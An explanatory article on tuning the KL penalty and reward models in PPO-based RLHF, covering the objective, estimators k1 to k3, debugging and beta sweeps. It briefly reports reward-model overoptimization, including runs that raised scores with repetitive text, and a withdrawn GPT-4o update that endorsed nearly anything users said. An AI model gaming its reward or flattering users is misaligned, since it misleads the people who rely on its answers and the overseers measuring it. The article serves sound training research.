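# Tuning the KL penalty and the reward model in PPO-based RLHF, and checking what the training did

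## How PPO-based RLHF works and what the KL penalty does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI adapted the method to language models between 2019 and 2022, first for short continuations of fiction and for summaries, then for the varied instructions that customers gave OpenAI's models. To raise the language model's scores, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a model through many small updates.

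A learned score only approximates what people want, so a model trained hard against it can end up producing text that scores well but reads badly. This is called overoptimization. To limit it, RLHF penalizes the model for drifting from the model it started as. This is the KL penalty, and the KL coefficient β sets its strength. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the most popular restraint of its kind in RLHF as of 2026.

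### From example answers to a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the three stages that have since become standard. They started with GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate example answers that the contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. In the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The third stage used PPO to raise that score on 31,000 prompts, without human labels. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter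 GPT-3.

The second stage exists because judging answers is easier than writing them. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer, and that choice is the whole data point. Nobody had to write a model answer or score either one.

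To turn such choices into scores, most projects assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the gap between two rewards:

P(people prefer a to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people choose the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0 means that people choose each answer half the time, while a gap of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model in which the last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), is replaced by a layer with a single output. Training adjusts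 the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made.

Comparisons between answers determine only the differences between their rewards. Adding 5 to every answer's score changes none of the predicted preferences, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

### Four models in memory

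PPO training needs four models at once. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, normally the SFT model, and is used to measure how far the policy has drifted. The reward model is also frozen. The value model trains alongside the policy and predicts how much reward the finished answer will receive, given the prompt and the part of the answer written so far.

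In each pass of the loop, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the KL penalty is calculated by comparing the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the answer's tokens. The penalised reward and the value model's forecasts are then used to calculate an advantage for each token, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than forecast. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, and the loop starts again with fresh answers.

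*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a value model that shared no parameters with the policy, because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training. The value model started as a copy of the reward model, and both were the same size as the policy. In later OpenAI work, Ouyang and colleagues also started the value model as a copy of the reward model, but they used 6-billion-parameter reward and value models even with the 175-billion-parameter policy, since larger reward models trained less stably and needed far more compute.

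### Two limits on change

Two separate mechanisms restrain the policy, and they are easy to mix up, partly because both compare one version of the model with another.

PPO's own limit is clipping, and its yardstick is the policy of a moment ago. For each token PPO takes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

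min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage brings none once its probability has fallen by 20%. Taking the minimum makes the rule one-sided: when a probability has moved the wrong way, the objective still counts the full error. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on the updates the average was −0.39, worse than random.

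None of this limits the total drift, because each new batch is measured against a new "previous policy". Even if clipping kept each token's probability from rising more than 20% per batch, a probability could grow about sixfold in ten batches, and Ouyang and colleagues trained for about 500.

The KL penalty restrains the policy's total drift over training, because it measures drift from a reference model that never changes. Ouyang and colleagues used it alongside PPO's clipping, with a clip range of ε = 0.2 and a KL coefficient of β = 0.02. Changing β changes which policy is best under the objective, while a smaller ε only shortens the steps, which may leave the policy less far along at the end of a run of fixed length.

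The notation adds to the confusion. Schulman and colleagues tested a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping and also wrote its coefficient as β, but that penalty compares the new policy with the previous one. Its best setting scored 0.74, a little worse than clipping. A software option labelled "KL coefficient" may refer to either penalty.

### The objective

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref answering a prompt x, it is

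KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

with the sum running over every possible answer y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The average of this quantity over prompts is the KL distance, though Lambert points out that "distance" is loose talk, since mathematicians ask more of a distance than KL divergence delivers. It is not even symmetric. A KL distance of 1 nat means that the policy's answers are, as a geometric average, e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

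The KL divergence is a sum over all possible answers, weighted by the policy's own probabilities, so it heavily penalizes a policy that often produces answers the reference model would almost never write. Answers that the policy has stopped producing contribute very little. The full sum is infeasible to compute, so training estimates it from sampled answers.

The training objective is then to maximise

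J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, put the penalty into the reward, so that each answer earns r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Averaged over the policy's answers, the two forms are identical.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their fiction tasks, the human judges rated only style, so the penalty alone was also meant to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

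Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty would be needed even with a flawless reward model. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Better exploration or better human data would not prevent this collapse, because it follows from the objective itself. They grant that there is a case for wanting one good answer rather than a distribution, as when someone asks for a summary, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a language model's single most probable output is often poor.

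### The ideal solution

If the policy could be any distribution whatever, the best one would have an exact formula. Fix a prompt, drop x from the notation, and take −β outside the sum:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) × log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The product π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Call its total Z and divide by it:

π_ideal(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

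Put this into the line above and the objective becomes

J(π) = −β × KL(π ‖ π_ideal) + β × log Z

The last term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum lies at π = π_ideal. This distribution is the reference model's probability for each answer multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, π_ideal does too, whatever the reward.

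Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior. Suppose β = 1 and the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the ideal policy is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The last equation for J shows that PPO with a KL penalty moves the policy toward this posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

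Korbak and colleagues also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right frame, since reward maximisation without the penalty degenerates, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning get comparable results. Practitioners can use the argument to distinguish two problems that need different remedies. The reward model and β may define a bad target, or PPO may approximate a good target badly. Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing β.

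### Three answers worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, of 50, 150 and 300 tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to Z = 1.75. Dividing by Z gives the ideal probabilities, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The same steps at other values of β give the rest of the table.

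| | Probability of 50 / 150 / 300 tokens | Mean length (tokens) | Mean reward | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 / 0.25 / 0.05 | 87.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 / 0.39 / 0.21 | 142 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 / 0.35 / 0.52 | 214 | 1.38 | 1.1 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.004 / 0.08 / 0.91 | 286 | 1.91 | 2.5 |

Halving β twice raises the mean answer length from 142 tokens to 286, even though the penalty has no term for length. Answers grow because the reward here rises with length, as it does for many real reward models (length bias), and a lower β lets the policy shift further toward high-reward answers. If the short answer had scored highest, the same change in β would have made answers shorter.

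Lowering β also brings diminishing returns. Going from β = 1 to 0.5 raises the reward by 0.57 and adds 0.85 nats of drift, while going from 0.5 to 0.25 raises it by 0.52 and adds 1.4 nats. Nearly all the drift comes from the long answer, which the reference model gave with probability 0.05. At β = 0.5, the long answer contributes 1.2 nats and the other two together contribute about −0.1. A policy that gave only the long answer would drift by 3.0 nats, the logarithm of 1/0.05. At β = 1 its objective would be 2 − 3.0 = −1.0, compared with 0.35 for an untrained policy and 0.56 for the ideal mixture.

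### Reward scale and β are one setting

Reward enters the ideal solution only as r/β, so multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. In the example, rewards of 0, 2 and 4 at β = 1 give the same probabilities as the row for β = 0.5, and so the same mean length and KL distance. Only the mean reward doubles, because every score has doubled. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing the whole objective by the reward scale a, which turns a penalty coefficient λ into a relative one, β = λ/a.

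By contrast, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the ideal probabilities. Rewards of 5, 6 and 7 would give the same values in every row, because the extra factor cancels in Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves more generally that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Its discussion of PPO cautions that a badly placed zero point can still make the training signal noisier.

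A value of β means little without the scale of the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues only shifted the mean to zero, which keeps the scale produced by the Bradley-Terry fit. The same β would therefore restrain the policy by a different amount in each project. Its effect can also change within one project. If a new batch of labels is more consistent than the last, the fitted gaps between rewards grow, and an unchanged β restrains the policy less.

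When rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, exp(gap) is the odds that people prefer one answer to another, where gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. The ideal policy's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second are the reference model's odds times exp(gap/β). The ideal policy therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by the human preference odds at β = 1, and by the square of the human preference odds at β = 0.5.

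### Real runs stop short of the ideal

Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, which makes the exponent 50. If people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, the preferred answer's probability relative to the other would grow by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, and the ideal policy would produce almost nothing but the top-scoring answer to each prompt. Their run sampled about 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt, which is far too few to find the best of all possible answers. At such a low β, the formula therefore shows which way training pushes the policy but is little help in predicting where training will end.

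Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall directly. They replaced human judgment with a known reward, a classifier of positive and negative product reviews. They then estimated the ideal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO fell well short of the ideal reward at the same KL distance. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could make the comparison only at modest KL distances, because at larger distances the reference model almost never produces the answers that are likely under the ideal policy.

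More training does not help if the policy cannot represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an extreme case, a toy policy that chooses each token by looking only at the previous one. At β = 0.02, across eight random starting models, 99.6% of the policy's output was valid, but it had collapsed onto a small part of the target distribution. Its total variation distance from the target (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap) was 0.70, although a policy of the same kind could reach 0.36. This is probably because the weighting in the KL divergence penalizes a policy only slightly for leaving out parts of the target. Large language models are far more flexible than this toy policy, so its numbers should not be applied to them.

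Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes reached quite different KL distances, which made the finished models hard to compare. A report of a PPO run should therefore give both β and the KL distance the run reached.

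## Computing the KL penalty during training

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL distance, but PPO needs a reward for every token of every sampled answer. The training code therefore has to compute per-token rewards from the reward model's single score for each answer and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to its tokens. Small choices in this computation change what the policy learns, and one common choice cancels the penalty.

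### From a sampled answer to per-token rewards

After the policy finishes writing an answer, Lambert's code passes the finished text once through the policy and once through the reference model, which generates no text of its own. At every position, both models output a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the log-softmax function converts these logits into log-probabilities. The code keeps only the log-probabilities of the tokens that the policy wrote.

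At each token, the code subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's to get the token's log-ratio, then multiplies it by β to get the token's penalty. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratios add up to log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the quantity in the objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each token gets its own penalty and the reward model's score comes at the end of the answer. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes PPO as giving the score only to the end-of-text token and counting later rewards as much as earlier ones.

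Suppose the policy writes four ordinary tokens and an end-of-text token, the reward model scores the answer at 1.5, and β = 0.1.

| Token | Policy's probability | Reference model's probability | Log-ratio | Reward for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.693 | −0.069 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.693 | +0.069 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.609 | −0.161 |
| 5 (end of text) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.223 | 1.5 − 0.022 = 1.478 |
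| Whole answer | 0.0432 | 0.0069 | 1.833 | 1.317 |

Token 4 gets the largest penalty, because the policy gives it five times the reference model's probability. Token 3 gets a small bonus, because the policy now gives it half the reference model's probability. This bonus is correct, because the KL distance is an average over many answers and single terms can have either sign.

PPO credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that token onward. These totals are 1.317 for token 1, 1.386 for tokens 2 and 3, 1.317 for token 4 and 1.478 for token 5. Token 2 has no penalty itself, but its total is below 1.5 because of the tokens after it. A token that leads to text the reference model would rarely produce therefore gets a lower total, even if the token itself is ordinary. Most code then combines these totals with the value model's predictions, using generalized advantage estimation, to make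 the training signal less noisy.

### Three ways to estimate the KL distance

The log-ratio is only one of the estimates in common use. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described three. Write r for the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first, k1, is the log-ratio itself. It is unbiased, but it is noisy because large positive and negative values have to cancel in the average. The second, k2, is never negative and varies less, but it is biased, and its average is close to the KL divergence only while the two distributions are similar.

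Schulman designed k3 to avoid both faults. It adds r − 1 to k1. When tokens are sampled from the policy, r − 1 averages zero because the reference model's probabilities sum to 1, so the estimate stays correct on average. The added term also offsets part of the noise. k3 is never negative, because log r is never greater than r − 1. For the five tokens above, k1 adds up to 1.83, k2 to 1.80 and k3 to 1.33.

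To compare the three estimators, Schulman drew ten million samples from one normal distribution and estimated its divergence from another. When the true KL divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Getting the average to within about 10% of the true value therefore takes about 40,000 samples with k1 but only 200 with k3. When the true divergence was 0.5, the standard deviations were much closer, at 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3. In that case, k2 overestimated the divergence by 25%.

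The k3 estimator can perform worse with language models than it did in this test. If the policy samples a token to which it assigns probability 0.001 and the reference model assigns 0.5, k1 is −6.2 and k3 is 493. A single k3 value that large can dominate the batch average.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a different remedy, a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever that average is available. A language model outputs the whole next-token distribution at every position, so the code can compute this average by summing over the vocabulary instead of relying on the one token drawn. This requires handling two full distributions per position instead of two numbers.

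### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

In the example above, the penalty is part of the reward. PPO treats it as a plain number and uses it, like any other reward, to decide how far to raise or lower a token's probability. The alternative is to add β times the estimate to the training loss and differentiate the estimate directly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) made this approach popular, usually with k3. GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value model.

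The two placements give different gradients. A change in the policy alters the KL distance in two ways: it changes the log-ratio of each answer, and it changes how often the policy writes each answer. For any estimate k, the full gradient has a term for each effect:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k × ∇log π(y|x)]

Automatic differentiation cannot pass through the random sampling of an answer, so a penalty in the loss gives only the first term, while a penalty in the reward gives only the second.

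For k1 the first term is zero. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of k1 is just ∇log π(y|x), and its average is

Σ π(y|x) × ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. With k1 in the loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient, and raising β adds noise without pulling the policy back toward the reference model. The true gradient comes entirely from the second term, which is why k1 belongs in the reward.

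A case with two possible tokens illustrates all the combinations. The policy gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The table shows the expected gradient of the penalty with respect to A's logit, at β = 1. The true value is 0.222, and a positive number means training pushes A's probability down, toward the reference model's 0.5.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
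|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| k3 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

With k2 or k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy in the wrong direction, further from the reference model. Both estimators penalize B more than A (0.58 versus 0.10 with k3), because B's probability has changed by the larger factor. But the policy already produces B less often than the reference model does, and the penalty makes B rarer still.

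In the loss, k2 gives exactly the right gradient in this example. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this holds in general for a single position, even though the value of k2 is wrong. Using k1 in the loss gives the wrong gradient, despite its correct value. Using k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence, from reference model to policy, which penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to text the reference model would generate.

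*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a KL penalty in the loss treats each token alone and ignores how an early token changes the penalties of later ones. This limitation applies even to k2. Putting the penalty in the reward includes the effect on later tokens, as the totals for the five-token answer showed.

Yao and colleagues also explain why GRPO users can't simply move the penalty into the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A penalty added beforehand changes both the average and the standard deviation, and it is the same for every token in an answer. This objection does not apply to PPO with a value model, which does not standardise rewards within a group.

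### How the placements performed in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics questions. They tested k1 and k3 in each placement, using β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The policy generated five answers per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long.

| Set-up | Expected gradient | Result |
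|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable; best scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several β values |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable; lower scores than k1 in the reward |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, but at β = 0.05 it scored about the same as with no penalty, as expected when the k1 term's gradient averages zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term still adds noise, which would explain why a larger β could destabilize training without restraining the policy.

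Which of the two stable set-ups performed better depended on the model. At β = 0.05, Qwen with k1 in the reward outperformed Qwen with k3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, k3 in the loss did better, by 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. Shah and colleagues measured the trained models' entropy and forward KL divergence to find the cause, but neither explained the difference.

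Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient. With k3 in both places, training was stable and out-of-domain scores were the best of any set-up. This is good evidence that the missing term, rather than k3 itself, had caused the trouble.

None of these runs used PPO with a learned reward model. The reward was verifiable, meaning that a program checked the final answer against the known one. Shah and colleagues also replaced the value model with a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question. The gradient algebra holds for any reward, so the case against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward also applies to RLHF, though the gains may differ in size. Higher β lowered scores throughout, but a program that checks answers is much harder to fool than a reward model, so the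 penalty had less to protect against.

PPO also differs in taking several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is slightly different from the one that generated the answers, and none of the four set-ups has an exactly correct gradient. Shah and colleagues tested k1 in the reward with four updates per batch, and training remained stable. In asynchronous training, where the answers come from a copy of the policy several updates old, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, both at β = 0.005, stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

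### A fixed β or an adaptive controller

The simplest policy for β is to choose a number and keep it. To make runs with different random seeds comparable, Ziegler and colleagues instead fixed a target KL distance and let β vary. After each batch, their controller compares the measured KL distance with a target:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

In one experiment, the target KL divergence was 8 nats. If the measured KL is 10 nats and β is 0.05, the relative error is 2/8 = 0.25, which the clip reduces to 0.2. The new β is 0.05 × 1.02 = 0.051. At 9 nats, the error would be 0.125 and β would rise to only 0.0506. The same rule lowers β when the KL is below the target.

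Since β can change by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. A policy that drifts quickly can overshoot the KL target long before β is large enough to restrain it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run of this kind. The controller started at β = 0.05, and midway through training the reward began to fall. The policy had moved so far from its starting point that the KL term outweighed the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward, but at a much larger KL distance.

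Besides making runs comparable, a controller compensates for the scale of the reward. If every score doubles, it raises β until the KL returns to the target. However, choosing the target is no easier than choosing β.

Libraries have largely returned to fixed values. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, had an adaptive controller in version 0.11.4 but lost it in a later rewrite. Open-instruct, another open training codebase, uses a fixed β of 0.05 and applies the penalty directly in the loss. Several recent recipes for training agents with verifiable rewards, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

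Placement is a setting in several libraries. For k1 in the reward, Shah and colleagues list the following options:

- In veRL, set `use_kl_in_reward` to true and `kl_penalty` to "kl".
- In OpenRLHF, leave `use_kl_loss` unset and set `kl_estimator` to "k1".
- In SkyRL, set `use_kl_in_reward` to true and `kl_estimator_type` to "k1".

### Why published values of β do not transfer

Papers often report β without the details needed to interpret it. The values below come from set-ups that differ in almost every other respect. The sources include *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compares methods of training on preferences, and *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which trains a model to write in several styles at once.

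| Source | β | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Fixed, or adaptive toward a target | Learned; variance of 1 on the reference model's answers | k1 in the reward |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | Learned; mean shifted to zero, scale left as fitted | k1 in the reward |
| *Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* | Adaptive from 0.05 | Learned | In the reward |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models | Learned | k1 in the reward |
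| *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting* | Adaptive from 0.2–0.4 | Combined outputs of style classifiers | TRL's PPO penalty |
| Shah and colleagues | 0.05–1; 0.005 when asynchronous | 1 if correct, 0 if not | k1 or k3, in the reward or loss |
| Open-instruct, according to Lambert | 0.05 | Varies with the task | In the loss |

The value 0.05 appears in four rows and means something different in each. Drift from the reference model improves the objective only if the reward gained exceeds the KL penalty, which is β times the KL distance. The largest KL distance that can be worthwhile is therefore the gain in reward divided by β. With a verifiable reward, the gain cannot exceed 1, so the limit at β = 0.05 is 20 nats. With a reward model whose scores rise by 3 during training, the limit at the same β is 60 nats.

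GRPO complicates the comparison further, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If half the answers to a question are correct, the scaled rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2. If one in ten is correct, they differ by 3.3. The same β therefore restrains the policy less on hard questions than on moderately difficult ones. With k1 in the loss, no value of β restrains the policy.

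### Faults and how they show in the logs

The first check can be done before any training. The policy and the reference model start out identical, so every log-ratio should be zero, and PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities should be 1. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, who reproduced OpenAI's work on summaries in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), identify dropout as one cause of failure. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same text gets different log-probabilities on each pass, which makes both the KL penalty and PPO's ratio unreliable. They turned it off in all three stages of training.

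**A negative KL estimate.** Single answers often have a negative k1, but the average over a large batch should not stay below zero. If it does, the answers probably came from a different distribution than the one being scored. For answers drawn from another distribution q, k1 averages KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π), which is negative whenever q is closer to the reference model than to the policy. This can happen when an outdated copy of the policy generates the answers, or when the log-probability calculation ignores the sampling temperature. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the temperature problem by building the temperature into the model, dividing its logits by 0.7 in the style tasks, so that sampling and training used the same probabilities. Subtracting the two models' log-probabilities in the wrong order also makes the estimate negative. A negative penalty increases the reward, so PPO will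 train the policy to make the estimate even more negative.

The same symptom can come from using k1 in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested k1 with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it left to right. The KL estimate fell sharply below zero and the gradients grew out of control, while k2 stayed smooth.

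Logging only k3 would hide tokens sampled from the wrong distribution, because k3 cannot go negative. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the function still returns a nonnegative number on such tokens but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. It is safer to log k1 as well, since k1 can go negative.

Language models are trained on batches of equal-length sequences, so code fills short answers with padding tokens. Many projects use the end-of-text token for this. Huang and colleagues advise against it because the code that ignores padding during SFT then also ignores the real end-of-text token, so the model never learns to stop and its answers run to the length limit. They used a separate padding token, and their trained models ended their summaries properly.

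If rewards are suddenly too low, the code may be reading the reward model's score at the wrong token. A reward model outputs a number at every token, but training makes only the one at the end meaningful. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the score at the end-of-text token was 0.65, while the numbers at earlier tokens were mostly between −7 and −2. Their code finds the end-of-text token by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one. If padding and end-of-text are the same token, that search lands one place early, where the number in the example was 0.24. An answer cut off at the length limit has no end-of-text token, so its last number is not a valid score.

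**Clipping the log-ratio can make the KL curve flatten while the text gets worse.** Some code clips each answer's log-ratio to between −τ and τ so that rare extreme answers do not destabilise training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that this reduces sampling noise but leaves an error that more data does not remove. With τ = 10 and β = 0.05, the penalty on an answer cannot exceed 0.5. Once the log-ratio passes 10, further drift adds no penalty and is visible only if the unclipped log-ratio is logged.

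If the KL curve looks too small, the log may be showing an average per token instead of a total per answer. For a 200-token answer, 0.05 nats per token is 10 nats in total. The log may also be showing a different quantity. In Lambert's example code for GRPO, "approximate KL" compares the policy with the version that generated the batch, not with the reference model. That number can stay tiny throughout a run even if the policy drifts far from the reference model.

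Lambert treats a very large KL distance as a sign of a bug or a broken model. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting* discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because those runs tended to raise their scores with repetitive text. That threshold is specific to the paper's task and answer length, but a sharp rise in KL is a good reason to read the model's answers before continuing training.

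## Choosing the KL coefficient

Published values of β rarely transfer from one project to another, so practitioners usually find a good value with a sweep. They train several policies that differ only in β, then compare them on a measure of quality that was not used in training.

The comparison needs two scores. The proxy reward comes from the reward model used to train the policy, and the gold reward comes from people or from a larger model used in their place. Both usually rise early in a run. Later, the proxy reward may keep rising while the gold reward falls, and a good β keeps the policy from reaching that stage.

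### Running the sweep

1. Rescale the reward model so that its scores have a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers. β then keeps roughly the same meaning if the reward model changes later.
2. Choose values of β a factor of ten apart, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.
3. Train one policy at each value, keeping everything else the same, and save about 20 checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) per run.
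4. Generate answers from every checkpoint to the same few hundred prompts, none of them from the training set. Record the proxy reward, the gold reward and the KL distance.
5. Plot both rewards against KL distance and find where the gold reward peaks.
6. Repeat with values two or three times apart around the best β, using at least two random seeds.

An estimate of how much the reward can rise narrows the range of β to try before training. The optimal policy drifts from the reference model by at most that gain divided by β. If scores can rise by about 3, a β of 1 limits the drift to about 3 nats, while a β of 0.001 allows about 3,000 nats, which is no limit in practice.

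The square root of the KL distance is a convenient horizontal axis. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so checkpoints saved at regular intervals are roughly evenly spaced on this axis.

People give the best gold rewards, but they are too slow and expensive to judge 80 checkpoints. A workable compromise is to score every checkpoint with a model trained on data the proxy never saw, then ask people to compare only the best few. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes how researchers at Anthropic trained such a model in 2022. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's score kept rising on the reward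 model it was trained against but not on the other one.

Two reward models trained on the same people's labels will share some faults. If the labelers favoured long answers, both scores will rise with length and the plot will show no problem. Even separate tests can miss a serious fault. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that endorsed nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Offline benchmarks had looked good and users in A/B tests had preferred the new model. Expert testers had said it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

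The shapes of the curves usually show which way to move β:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| KL distance levels off early, and both rewards level off with it | β too high | Lower β |
| KL distance keeps growing; proxy reward climbs while gold reward peaks and falls | β too low for the length of the run | Raise β, or use an earlier checkpoint |
| KL distance and both rewards are still rising slowly at the end | Too few steps, or a low learning rate | Train longer before changing β |
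| Gold reward barely rises at any β before it falls | Weak reward model | Improve the reward model |

A β that is too high and a run that is too short both leave a small KL distance and a modest reward at the final checkpoint, so you need the KL and reward curves over training to tell them apart.

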